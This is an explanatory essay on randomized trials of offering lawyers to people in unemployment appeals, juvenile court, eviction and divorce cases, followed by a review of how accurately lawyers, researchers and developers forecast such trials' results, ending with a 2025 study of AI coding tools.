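The difference in wins was 4.7 percentage points before rounding. To test whether chance could explain it, the researchers used a computer to reassign the offers randomly 500,000 times, keeping every result the same. About half of the reassignments produced a difference at least as large, so the observed difference is not evidence of an effect. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −6 to +16 points. Adjusting for the claimants' characteristics with a statistical model narrows it to between −6 and +9. The model requires assumptions about how those characteristics relate to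 winning, but Greiner and Pattanayak consider them mild and prefer the narrower interval.

A large gain is therefore unlikely. The researchers also simulated trials in which the offer truly raised the win rate. When the true gain was 10 points, about 20% of the simulated trials showed a difference as small as the one in the actual trial. When it was 15 points, about 5% did. The researchers describe these results as odds of four to one and nineteen to one against gains of those sizes. That is a little loose, because the simulations estimate how often a trial would miss a 10-point gain, not how likely such a gain is.

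The data also fit smaller effects in either direction, such as a gain or loss of 5 points. A 5-point gain would mean one more win for every 20 offers, which a legal aid office might well think worth the effort. Judging from the width of the intervals, a trial like this had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the offer raised the win rate by about 16 points, or about 11 with the model.

The evidence for a delay is much stronger. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the computer's reassignments produced a difference in timing as large as the real one. Greiner and Pattanayak estimate that an offer made the wait about 40% longer, with a 95% interval of 20% to 70%. The averages in the table use a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few very slow cases from dominating. The plain averages differ by about 11 days. The delay probably occurs because students ask for postponements. Hearings usually take place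 within a few weeks of the appeal, and a student who has just met the client needs time to prepare.

A two-week delay matters more in these appeals than in most courts. Federal rules call for states to decide 60% of them within 30 days. A worker whom the adjuster wrongly turned down gets her back pay when she wins, but has no benefits while she waits. Roughly a third of the clinic's callers were in that position. The evidence of delay is weaker when the analysis covers only people who were first denied benefits, and the researchers did not observe when anyone's checks arrived. A worker whom the adjuster had approved could even welcome a delay, because her payments continued until the judge ruled. If she then lost, the state would try to recover what it had overpaid her.

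The trial also included a small test of expert judgment. After each telephone interview, the student rated the case from one to five on its strength, how much the caller could help with it and how much time it would take. Before the trial, the clinic had chosen clients by similar criteria. Adjusting for the ratings did not change the results or narrow the intervals. If the ratings had predicted well who would win, the adjustment would have narrowed the intervals by removing some of the noise. Greiner and Pattanayak take this as mild evidence that one can learn little from a telephone interview about whether a lawyer would change the result, though they accept that a five-point scale is crude.

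The clinic had joined the study largely to learn which callers it helped most. The researchers split the data in more than a dozen ways and found no group with a statistically significant gain under both of their methods. Under one method, the gains were close to significant for women, people who had been fired and non-Hispanic Black claimants. Checking that many groups will probably turn up a few promising results by chance, so the researchers passed these findings on to the clinic as ideas to test.

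### Offers and actual representation

The readers who objected to measuring offers also objected to counting people who were offered help but never got a lawyer. Nonprofit Quarterly (2011) reported that the charity evaluator GiveWell also listed the focus on offers among the study's limitations. Greiner and Pattanayak compare the clinic to a football coach deciding whether to call more passes. He should look at the yards gained per pass he calls, because counting only completed passes leaves out the main risk of passing.

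Greiner and Pattanayak tried to estimate the effect of use, meaning representation by anyone, but about 39% of the people the clinic turned away found help elsewhere. The figure could be as high as 60%, because the agency could not tell whether people who withdrew had representatives. Greiner and Pattanayak call these people "Go-Getters" and guess that the energy it takes to find a second lawyer also helps in a hearing. A fair comparison would leave them out of both groups, but they can be identified only in the group turned away. Nobody knows who in the offered group would have kept looking after a refusal, and characteristics such as education did little to predict this.

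The resulting estimate of the effect on the chance of winning runs from −14 to +23 percentage points, an interval Greiner and Pattanayak call "so wide as to be useless". The only clear effect was that representation made cases take 1.5 to 2.4 times as long. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, says in its summary *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* that the use of other services "did not affect" the probability of winning, but Greiner and Pattanayak reached no firm conclusion about that.

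Bob Sable, one of the study's critics, said in a 2011 online symposium that Harvard students had sometimes given the names of people they turned away to Greater Boston Legal Services, which then called them. He suggested that because these people did not need to be Go-Getters to find a lawyer, perhaps one could simply compare people who had lawyers with those who did not. Greiner and Pattanayak reply that the students chose which names to pass on and may have picked the most sympathetic cases, which might have won without a lawyer.

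### What lawyers had believed

Before the trial, most published research suggested that representation made a large difference in these appeals, and that law students could provide it well. In 2006 Kenneth Owens, the state agency's director of hearings, reported that Boston-area claimants with representatives at their hearings were 19 to 24 percentage points more likely to win. Government officials and academics had called for guaranteed representation, and the American Bar Association had asked for a pilot program. Greiner and Pattanayak write that, as far as they know, nobody had thought an offer of a lawyer could hurt a client. But they mention in their footnotes that in 1989 the US Department of Labor worried that lawyers would slow these appeals down without changing the results.

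The optimistic studies compared people with and without representatives. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of such comparisons, in areas from immigration to divorce, and concluded that almost none could be trusted, though their results might still be correct. About half the studies reported at least some results without any measure of statistical uncertainty. Many, including Owens's, counted only cases that reached a hearing. Lawyers may persuade clients with weak cases to settle or withdraw, which would inflate the lawyers' success rate at hearings.

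The main problem is selection effects, which can come from judges, clients or lawyers. Research on juvenile courts shows how judges can create them. In seven of more than a dozen studies, children with lawyers were more likely to be locked up or removed from their homes, even after the researchers adjusted for the offense and the child's record. It is hard to believe the lawyers caused this. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that a court could not lock up a child unless the child had a lawyer or had waived the right to one. A judge who expected to lock a child up therefore had to make sure the child had a lawyer, while children in milder cases went without.

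Clients also select themselves. If Go-Getters are the ones who find lawyers, lawyers will look more effective than they are. But people may also be more likely to look for a lawyer when they expect to lose, which would make lawyers look less effective than they are.

Lawyers choose their clients too. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins will look for strong cases, while a legal aid office may look for close ones. The federal Board of Immigration Appeals made what Greiner and Pattanayak call a "breathtaking" claim that a volunteer lawyer program led to better results, even though the program picked the most meritorious cases, according to the Board's own report.

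Researchers usually try to correct for such differences by adjusting for the information in the court's files. These files rarely record a person's energy, persistence or ability to explain herself, which are the traits most likely to affect both whether she finds a lawyer and whether she wins. Some selection effects inflate the apparent benefit of a lawyer and others shrink it, so a reader can't correct for them by lowering every estimate. Greiner and Pattanayak make a possible exception for one study of a public housing eviction board, in which the researchers took unusual care over the problem.

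They present the contrast between Owens's 19 to 24 points and their own result as a sign of how badly selection can mislead. The contrast is weaker than it looks. Owens was estimating the effect of having a representative, and the clinic's offer raised the share of people who had one by only about 51 points, from 39% to 90%. If representation really added 19 to 24 points, the offer would have added about half of that:

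0.51 × 19 ≈ 10 and 0.51 × 24 ≈ 12

A gain of 10 to 12 points lies inside the wider interval but just outside the narrower one, so the trial casts doubt on Owens's figure without refuting it. The way he arrived at the figure is a stronger reason to distrust it.

### Three explanations

Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the offers of help made so little difference mainly because the clinic's callers were unusually capable or had unusually strong cases. Claimants the clinic turned away won 65% of their appeals against a denial, compared with 47% for claimants across the state. When the employer appealed, claimants the clinic turned away won 83% of the time, compared with 75% statewide. The comparison is rough because the statewide figures include other offices and other kinds of dispute. But claimants had to find the clinic's number, call it and get through an interview to enter the trial,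 and people who can do that may also be able to tell a judge why they lost their jobs.

Another possibility is that the tribunal worked well for people without lawyers. The adjuster had already collected the documents, and the judge asked the questions a lawyer would otherwise have asked. Or the issues may have been easy. The clinic's cases rarely needed expert witnesses, and a student could prepare a case in a few weeks. However, specialists disagree about how complex this area of law is.

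The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone in it had called the same clinic and faced the same tribunal. If the callers were unusually capable, the clinic should look for people who would never have called, since its lawyers might help them a great deal. If the tribunal was easy to use or the issues were simple, other legal aid offices may be making little difference in similar tribunals.

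Greiner and Pattanayak reject the idea that the students were poor advocates. They cite the competition for places, the close supervision, the clinic's reputation and their own observations. This is reasonable evidence, though it falls well short of a blind rating. They concede that a lawyer with years of experience in these appeals might have done better. They also doubt that the trial showed no clear gain in wins because too many people in the control group found lawyers, since the difference in representation between the groups was large enough to reveal the delay. That argument is less convincing, because the delay was a large effect and a moderate gain in wins would have been much harder to detect.

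### The critics

The legal aid world reacted quickly and mostly with hostility, according to Selbin, Charn and colleagues (2012) in *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice*. The four authors, who had spent most of their careers in legal services for the poor, describe several complaints besides the one about offers.

Some critics said that a trial of law students reveals nothing about experienced lawyers. Greiner and Pattanayak replied that very few lawyers specialize in these appeals, because the fees are low, so the clinic probably offered some of the best help a claimant could get. They also found the delay when they estimated the effect of representation from any source. But the critics were right that the result may not apply to experienced lawyers, because the trial did not compare them with students.

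Others objected that research takes time away from clients. Many feared, with reason, that politicians would use the result against legal aid. Congress had cut the budget of the federal Legal Services Corporation by 25% in the early 1980s and by another third in 1996. Selbin and colleagues share some of these concerns but think legal aid lawyers need such research. Offices already turn people away and choose whom to help without knowing whom they help most, and few measure what happens to their clients.

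Some legal aid lawyers complained that the random draw kept them from choosing the cases where a lawyer would make a difference. Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that lawyers can identify these cases, and they proposed a two-stage randomization to test whether they can. Some offices also objected on moral grounds to assigning help by chance.

The hardest criticism to answer is that a trial of individual cases can't measure what lawyers do to change the system. One of the 78 people offered help had been receiving full unemployment benefits when she took a seasonal part-time job, and the state reduced her benefits because of the extra pay. She then lost the job through her own fault. The state's rules kept the reduction in place indefinitely, even though the job would have ended with the season. The clinic appealed and then sued, and the agency agreed to change the regulation so that such reductions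 stop on the date the job was due to end.

That change may have helped many workers who never called the clinic. It came from one of the 207 cases in the trial, and the results are the same however the researchers code that case. To weigh the change properly, they would have needed to know how many people the old rule affected and whether any case in the control group had led to a similar change.

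Earlier advocacy may also have affected the results. Selbin and colleagues suggest that the tribunal may have been easy to use because Boston lawyers had spent decades bringing cases before it and pressing the agency to improve. If their work had raised everyone's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, both groups in the trial would have benefited equally, and the difference between them would still have been zero. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, an office that stopped taking these cases because of the result might make the tribunal less fair to people without lawyers.

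Greiner and Pattanayak accept that this is the most important limit of their method. They ask whether an office that wants to change the rules needs to represent a steady stream of ordinary clients, or could change them more cheaply through a few well-chosen test cases. They suspect a few cases would not be enough, because someone has to keep watching the agency after the rules change.

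## Randomized trials of legal help in eviction, divorce and juvenile cases

The Harvard clinic's offers of help had no detectable effect on who won an unemployment appeal, but that trial covered one clinic and one kind of hearing. Other researchers have randomized offers of a lawyer to boys in juvenile court, tenants facing eviction and low-income people seeking a divorce. Some of those offers changed outcomes a great deal, while others had no detectable effect. Two eviction trials in the same state, at about the same time, had different results.

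### Two juvenile courts

The earliest of these trials took place in the late 1960s in the juvenile courts of two large northern cities, which the researchers called Gotham and Zenith. According to *Do Lawyers Matter?* (Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski, 2016), a review of research on legal representation, a project of the National Council of Juvenile Court Judges hired lawyers straight out of law school, trained them, kept their caseloads small and required them to defend their clients aggressively. It then offered these lawyers to some of the boys at random. The trial covered 633 cases.

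*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports that in Zenith, 40% of the boys offered a lawyer were found delinquent, compared with 56% of the control group. Among those offered a lawyer, 49.8% of cases were dismissed, compared with 40.0% in the control group, and 9.9% were postponed (a "continuance"), compared with 3.9%. These two differences account for the whole gap in delinquency findings. In Gotham, the offers had no discernible effect, and after adjustment for the boys' backgrounds, those offered a lawyer sometimes did worse.

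The project prepared its lawyers in the same way for both cities, so the explanation probably lies in the courts. *In Defense of Youth*, Stapleton and Teitelbaum's 1972 book on the trial, argues that a lawyer's effectiveness depends largely on how the court structures its hearings and whether its staff will adapt to a lawyer who contests the case. Gotham's hearings were informal and the judge dominated them. According to Greiner and colleagues' summary of the book, judges there could discourage lawyers from insisting on a boy's right to stay silent, to confront witnesses and to keep out hearsay.

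Two courts are too few to establish this, and they differed in other ways. A 1986 study of other juvenile courts found the opposite pattern. Young people with lawyers did worse than those without in the more formal courts, and no differently in the informal ones. That study was observational and open to the same selection effects as other juvenile court research, so it is weaker evidence than the trial.

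### Tenants in New York City

The first randomized trial of lawyers for tenants covered 268 low-income tenants in New York City's housing court in 1993 and 1994. Seron, Frankel and colleagues reported it in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2001). About 22% of tenants with a lawyer had a final judgment entered against them, compared with 51% of those without one.

Those percentages compare tenants by whether they had a lawyer, so they may reflect selection effects. But Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski note that the differences were also large and statistically significant when the researchers compared everyone offered a lawyer with everyone else. Tenants offered a lawyer were less likely to default, less likely to face an eviction warrant and more likely to get an agreement that required repairs or a lower rent, even though 44% of them never had a lawyer and 4% of the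 control group found one elsewhere.

### Two eviction courts in Massachusetts

In 2008 a Boston Bar Association task force proposed pilot programs to test a right to a lawyer in some civil cases. It raised enough money for two, both for eviction cases. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy evaluated them for free, on condition that they could publish whatever they found. One pilot took place mostly in a specialized housing court and the other in an ordinary district court.

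In both trials, tenants first attended a clinic or meeting about the eviction process, and those whose landlords had already sued got help filling in the court forms. The researchers then randomly offered some tenants full representation by a legal aid lawyer. The rest had only *limited legal help*, or "unbundled" assistance, which means advice or help with part of a case. In the district court, this was the clinic alone. In the housing court, tenants could also use a "lawyer for the day", who joined them in hallway negotiations and mediation but did not appear before the judge or file motions.

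In the housing court trial, lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours on each case in the group offered full representation, and Greiner and colleagues estimate 1.7 hours in the other group.

| | Housing court, full representation offered | Housing court, limited help | District court, full representation offered | District court, limited help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 85 | 99 | 76 | 53 |
| Kept their homes | 33% | 34% | 66% | 38% |
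| Average rent saved, in months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Demanded a jury trial | 18% | 9% | 81% | 74% |
| Tenant's motions before judgment, per case | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.81 |

The rent figures compare what the landlord claimed with what the tenant ended up owing, and they cover only cases with substantial money in dispute. Savings in the district court averaged 9.4 months with a standard deviation of 20 months, so some very large savings probably raised the average.

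The offer of full representation raised the share of district court tenants who kept their homes by 28 percentage points, but had no visible effect in the housing court. The housing court trial was small, but its results make an effect of that size very unlikely. According to the researchers' statistical model, the offer changed the chance of losing the home by between −9 and +7 points. A cruder calculation from the raw percentages gives a margin of about 14 points on either side of the observed difference, which still excludes a 28-point gain. By the same method, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two trials' effects only about 1% of the time.

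Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski object that the housing court trial is poor evidence against the value of lawyers because it compared more help with less help, some tenants in each group did not get the help they were assigned, and the sample was small. They are right that the trial could not show how having a lawyer compares with having no help. But the district court trial was even smaller and its control group also received some help, yet its effect was still easy to see.

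### Court, lawyers or clients

The quality of the lawyer-for-the-day program doesn't seem to explain why full representation added so little in the housing court. If the program were that good, the housing court's control group should have done better than the district court's, which had only the clinic. The two groups kept their homes at similar rates, 34% and 38%, even though the district court tenants faced tougher opposition. About 90% of their landlords had lawyers, compared with around 60% in the housing court. Among the housing court's control tenants whose cases reached court, just over half used the program. Greiner and colleagues warn that comparing groups across the two trials is risky, because tenants were not randomly assigned to a court. Still, the comparison suggests that full representation in the housing court achieved little more than a clinic.

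Differences between the clients might explain this. The district court's legal aid office wrote to tenants shortly after their landlords sued, and put forward only the cases in which it thought a lawyer could turn a bad result into a good one. The housing court's office waited for tenants to call and did not screen cases this way. Its callers may have been better able to look after themselves, as Greiner and Pattanayak suspected of the people who called the Harvard clinic. If so, the tenants in the housing court's control group should have done well, but two-thirds of them lost their homes.

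Screening is harder to dismiss. Greiner and colleagues point out that even an unscreened group should include some tenants whom a lawyer can help, so the offer should have made some difference. That is true, but the difference could easily have been too small to detect. Suppose that a third of the housing court tenants had cases that would have passed the district court office's screen, that each gained as much as the district court tenants did, and that the others gained nothing. The average gain would have been

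0.33 × 28 ≈ 9 points

A trial of 184 cases would usually miss an effect of that size.

The courts also worked differently. Before a housing court judge would hear a case, the parties nearly always had to attend a "mediation" run by a court employee called a housing specialist, who could investigate the facts, suggest terms and predict how the judge would rule. If they didn't settle there, the judge pressed them to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached litigation had a hearing with evidence. Lawyers may be unable to change much in a system like this, as they were in Gotham.

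The last explanation is that the lawyers in the two trials had different styles. The housing court lawyers tried to settle without making trouble for the landlord or the court. They seldom filed motions or advised tenants to demand a jury, although jury trials are hard to schedule and the delay can give a tenant leverage. The district court lawyers did both far more often. Demanding a jury was not enough by itself, because 74% of the district court's control group did so and most of them still lost their homes. A jury demand may worry a landlord only when the tenant has a lawyer who can conduct the trial.

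Greiner and colleagues think the two trials, along with the juvenile one, begin to make a case for assertive lawyering. The juvenile trial supports that case less than it seems to, because its lawyers were told to be aggressive in both cities and this worked only in Zenith. In Massachusetts, the effect of the lawyers' style is also hard to separate from the effect of the court, because a single judge presided over almost every hearing in the housing court trial. Cooperation may have been a sensible response to that judge, and a more combative lawyer might have done no better.

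### Memphis, with and without rental aid

A trial that began in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2022 provides the best evidence so far on why lawyers help in some places and not others, because a program that paid tenants' back rent ended halfway through. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) compares 307 tenants facing eviction who were randomly offered a free lawyer with 833 who got no offer. Most of the cases concerned unpaid rent. A local housing nonprofit, The Works, supplied the lawyers but couldn't help everyone who applied. The organizers explain in *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025) that a lottery let them choose between otherwise identical cases without favoritism.

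Tennessee law gives tenants few defenses against eviction. A landlord can evict over any amount of unpaid rent, and a tenant can't use the landlord's failure to make repairs as a defense unless she gave notice before she stopped paying. The applicants had monthly incomes of about $1,300 and rents of more than $900, and they owed their landlords about $2,000. Those who lost the lottery received an email with basic information about their rights, so this trial came closer than the Massachusetts ones to comparing a lawyer with no help.

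Within 180 days, 61% of the control group had an eviction judgment against them. The offer of a lawyer lowered that share by 13.9 percentage points. Because it raised the share of tenants represented by the program by 61 points, the effect of use was about

13.9 / 0.61 ≈ 23 points

Tenants offered legal help also owed their landlords $733 less on average under the court's judgments, and their landlords were more likely to drop or settle the case.

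The rental aid program was a $100 million pandemic measure that typically paid a tenant's back rent plus one month of future rent. Until it stopped paying at the end of 2022, having a lawyer cut eviction judgments by 37 percentage points. Afterward the effect was 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 21 points. In this later period, lawyers still lowered the share of tenants with a judgment at 30 days by 18.6 points, but most of this advantage had gone by 180 days. On average, lawyers gained tenants about three weeks.

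The date of the case, unlike the offer, was not random, so something else could have changed around the new year. Ten days before the program ended, Caspi and Rafkin registered their plan to compare the two periods, which makes it less likely that they found a pattern by searching for one. They found no other changes in eviction policy or in the mix of applicants that would explain the drop. They also showed that a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of getting rental aid by about 24 percentage points. When they adjusted for who received the aid, the effect of the offer in the earlier period shrank most of the way toward its later level. That adjustment assumes that tenants who got the aid were otherwise similar to those who didn't, so it is weaker evidence than the random offer.

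Rental aid alone doesn't seem to prevent many evictions, according to other research that Caspi and Rafkin cite. A lawyer could get the court to postpone the case, persuade the landlord that a check was on its way, and ask him to drop the case in return. The program also offered about 200 tenants a counselor, usually a social worker or law student, instead of a lawyer. A counselor's help did not appear to be enough, but many of these tenants heard from one only long after their cases were over, so this was a poor test of whether someone cheaper could do the lawyer's job.

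The study was still a working paper in May 2026, when the two economists discussed it in Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a podcast episode from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. Their main conclusion was the same as in the 2024 draft, but some of their numbers had changed. For the earlier period, they now put the judgment rate at 63% without an offer and 20% with a lawyer. They attributed about half of the later drop to the loss of rental aid, a smaller share than the draft's most detailed estimate.

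### What court records miss

Once the rental aid had gone, the Memphis lawyers had little effect on eviction judgments, but tenants still valued them. In that later period, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various amounts of cash. They carried out some of the choices, so tenants had a reason to answer truthfully. On average, tenants wanted $691 to give up the lawyer, about twice what the lawyer cost the program. About 42% preferred the lawyer to $1,000, although the average applicant earned about $1,400 a month.

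To check whether tenants had misunderstood the question, the researchers asked about an iPad in the same way, and tenants valued it at only $108. Tenants were somewhat optimistic on average about what the lawyers could do, but correcting for this still left a value of more than $600. When asked for their reasons, 63% said that a lawyer would reduce their stress and 56% that a lawyer could help them negotiate out of court. Only 39% mentioned fighting the eviction in court, which is what the judgments measure.

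This makes a large difference to whether the program looks worthwhile. Economists sometimes divide what a program is worth to its recipients by its net cost to the public. Caspi and Rafkin first estimated the worth of a lawyer from the wages that tenants would keep by avoiding an eviction judgment, and got $75. The net cost was about $260, so the two methods give

75 / 260 ≈ 0.3 and 691 / 260 ≈ 2.7

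The city would do better to hand out cash if the first figure is right, and to hire lawyers if the second is. Neither figure includes the effects on landlords or rents. The second also comes from people who had applied for a lawyer, and tenants who never applied may value one less.

Court records also leave out tenants who move under pressure without a judgment. Caspi and Rafkin surveyed tenants four to six months after the tenants applied and found that about 66% of those who answered had been forced out, more than a third of them informally. Lawyers had no detectable effect on informal evictions or moves. But only 39% of the tenants contacted answered, and those with a judgment answered at a different rate from the rest, so these results are much less certain than the court results.

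Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski acknowledge in their review that earlier research on lawyers had mostly ignored how clients felt about the process. They cite evidence that people who feel a court has heard them consider the legal system fairer and are more likely to obey the law later. A randomized trial that counted only judgments would not show whether tenants lost this benefit if an AI tool replaced their lawyer.

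### Divorce in Philadelphia

Landlords start eviction cases, but someone who wants a divorce has to start the case herself and see it through, because only a court can end a marriage. *Using random assignment to measure court accessibility for low-income divorce seekers* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Philadelphia in which Greiner and others randomly assigned 311 low-income people to get either access to a volunteer lawyer or minimal help. Three years later, 46% of the first group had divorced in the proper court, compared with 9% of the second.

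That 37-point effect of the offer is the largest in any of these trials. Skilled legal argument probably explains little of it. A divorce case stops if the person who wants the divorce misses a step, whereas an unemployment appeal could go forward without a lawyer. The trial counted only divorces in the proper court, so it may have missed some that people in the control group obtained elsewhere.

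### What lawyers contribute

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur reached a similar conclusion in *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), which combined earlier studies of lawyers' effects on civil cases. She found that knowledge of the law explained surprisingly little of the advantage of having a lawyer. Lawyers made the most difference where they guided clients through procedures that lawyers find simple, and where their presence led courts to follow their own rules.

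Sandefur's data were mostly observational, so selection effects may have distorted them. Observational estimates of how much lawyers help can be very large. Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski mention one from Philadelphia's housing court in which tenants with lawyers were nineteen times more likely to win. In the Massachusetts district court, where a randomized offer of representation had a large effect, tenants who received the offer were 1.7 times as likely to keep their homes. Sandefur's explanation may be right even if the studies she combined overstated how much lawyers help.

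The Memphis trial gives it some support. Two of the program's lawyers were full-time staff who handled evictions regularly. The other 14 came from outside practices in fields such as estates and personal injury, and had only brief training in eviction law. The staff lawyers got significantly more postponements. Their clients also avoided judgments somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Cases went to whichever lawyer was free, which isn't random, but the two groups of clients looked similar.

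If Sandefur is right, an expert who rates a tenant's draft answer is mainly judging the part of a lawyer's work that matters less. The expert could tell whether the draft states the right defenses, but not whether anyone asked for a postponement, found money for the back rent or got the court to apply its own rules. A drafting tool may do none of those last three things.

The table shows the main result of each trial. Where possible, it compares everyone offered a lawyer with everyone not offered one.

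| Trial | Cases | Outcome | Offered a lawyer | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile court, Zenith | 633 in both cities | Found delinquent | 40% | 56% |
| Juvenile court, Gotham | 633 in both cities | Found delinquent | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| New York housing court | 268 | Final judgment against tenant | 22% (with a lawyer) | 51% (without a lawyer) |
| Massachusetts district court | 129 | Lost the home | 34% | 62% |
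| Massachusetts housing court | 184 | Lost the home | 67% | 66% |
| Memphis, with rental aid | 1,140 in both periods | Eviction judgment within 180 days | About 39% | 63% |
| Memphis, after rental aid | 1,140 in both periods | Eviction judgment within 180 days | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Philadelphia divorce | 311 | Divorced within three years | 46% | 9% |

Lawyers made a large difference where the case could not proceed without them, where the court let them contest it, or where they could bring in outside money. Rental aid may account for more of this pattern than legal procedure does. The lawyers in the New York trial could also negotiate for emergency rental aid, and Rafkin said in the Proof Over Precedent interview that the availability of such aid explains a little over half of the variation between eviction studies. With so few trials, however, several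 other explanations would fit the results about as well. More evidence may come from Tulsa, Oklahoma, where researchers randomized offers of free lawyers in two ZIP codes with high eviction rates, according to the trial's registration, *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context* (2025).

This dependence on local conditions limits how much a legal aid office elsewhere can learn from any one trial. Caspi pointed out in the same interview that a trial covering only one half of the Memphis study would have been misleading. Researchers who stopped at the end of 2022 would have concluded that lawyers prevent a large share of evictions there, while those who started in 2023 would have concluded that lawyers mostly delay them.

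## How well experts predict the results of trials

A legal aid office that can't rely on a trial from another city could ask experienced housing lawyers what a new program would achieve in its own court. This takes a different skill from rating a draft, which means comparing finished work with a standard the rater knows. To forecast the program's effect, the lawyers would have to predict what the client, the opponent and the judge would do, and also what would happen without the program. Expectations before the Harvard trial seem to have been too high, but one example is weak evidence of how well experts forecast in general.

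### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, collected forecasts from 481 American lawyers in 44 states. Each lawyer picked a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, of achieving at least that result. The researchers called each lawyer back after the case ended. About 70% of the cases were civil, and 59% of all cases settled out of court.

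On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goals, and 57% of them succeeded. That error is fairly small, but some groups were further off. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average forecast of 27%, yet 48% of them succeeded. Forecasts between 46% and 65% were about right. Lawyers who gave forecasts above 65% were overconfident, and generally more so the higher their forecasts were. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average forecast of 81%, and 63% of them succeeded.

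The most confident lawyers therefore did better than the least confident ones by only about 15 percentage points, although their forecasts differed by 54. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers civil cases and the second covers all cases. Random error in the forecasts would also make the difference in results smaller than the difference in forecasts to some extent, because the highest forecasts tend to be ones that err upward. Random error doesn't explain why the average forecast was too high.

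More experienced lawyers did not forecast better. Those with more than ten years in practice forecast a 63% chance of success on average and succeeded 55% of the time, while those with ten years or less forecast 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. The researchers also asked some of the lawyers, before they gave a forecast, to list reasons they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without this exercise, and 18 lawyers declined to give any reasons.

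Lawyers may keep making overconfident forecasts partly because they remember some misses as successes and so see no reason to be more cautious. When researchers made follow-up calls without reminding the lawyers of the goals they had set, about 66% said they had reached their goals, but only 57% had. Two-thirds of those who fell short were pleased with the result anyway.

The study has no outcomes for 331 of the 859 lawyers who gave a forecast, because courts postponed their trials until after the study ended, and those cases may have gone differently from the rest. Years in practice are also a crude measure of experience with a particular kind of case. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a 1990 study of Dutch criminal lawyers by Marijke Malsch, in which the more confident lawyers did win more often and specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners.

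A lawyer could forecast her cases with perfect calibration and still not know how much she had helped, because some of the clients whose wins she predicted would have won without her.

### Forecasts of a field trial

Researchers can test forecasts of a trial's effects by collecting them before releasing the results. Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, did this with 280 people, mostly political science faculty and graduate students in the United States, along with research staff in Pakistan. The forecasters read about a trial in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, in which politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents. Some messages ended with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The trial measured whether the calls changed what people thought of the politician and the government, and whether they would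 hold the politician accountable.

The calls had almost no effect. Across six comparisons, the measured effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.10. Ahrenshop and colleagues call the forecasters unrealistically optimistic, and in relative terms they were, since many forecasts were over five times too high. But even 0.10 standard deviations is a small effect, and a small trial could not have shown that the forecasts were wrong.

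They made larger errors about whether people would take part. On average, they predicted that 49% of households would answer the phone and that 51% of those would answer the question. In fact, 73% answered the phone and 24% of those answered the question. The errors partly cancel out:

0.49 × 0.51 ≈ 0.25 and 0.73 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18

The forecasts imply that about 25% of households would get as far as answering the question, but about 18% did. Someone who checked only the combined figure would overestimate how well the forecasters understood the process.

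The researchers also tested how forecasters responded to bad news. Before asking for predictions of how many people would take part, they told some forecasters that an earlier pilot with 1,200 households had found no statistically significant effects. Among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with research on information technology and government, those who learned of the pilot's results gave forecasts that were 16 points lower than those who didn't, and closer to the actual result. Forecasters who considered themselves familiar with the field gave almost the same forecast either way.

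Ahrenshop and colleagues conclude that experts hold firmly to the belief that such programs work, but their evidence is narrower. Experts' forecasts differed from other people's on how many people would answer the question, but not on how many would pick up the phone, and the researchers do not show a difference in forecasts of the calls' effects. The experts may also have assumed that nobody would expand a failed pilot without fixing it first, as the researchers acknowledge.

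One suggestion is that a forecaster with no special knowledge should expect an effect of zero, because about half of randomized trials in economics have null results. This goes a little too far, since a null result often means that a trial couldn't distinguish a small effect from none. But it is a useful reminder for forecasters who always predict positive effects.

### AI coding tools in 2025 and since

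The best-known test of forecasts about AI took place between February and June 2025, when coding tools were much weaker than they are now. The evaluation group METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 AI researchers to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy.

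The table converts the forecasts and the result into minutes, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| AI researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers and the outside experts all expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. The developers' forecasts were closer than the outside experts', though weeks of using the tools hardly changed their minds. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They knew their own work well but misjudged the effect of AI, and judging that effect requires a comparison with working without it.

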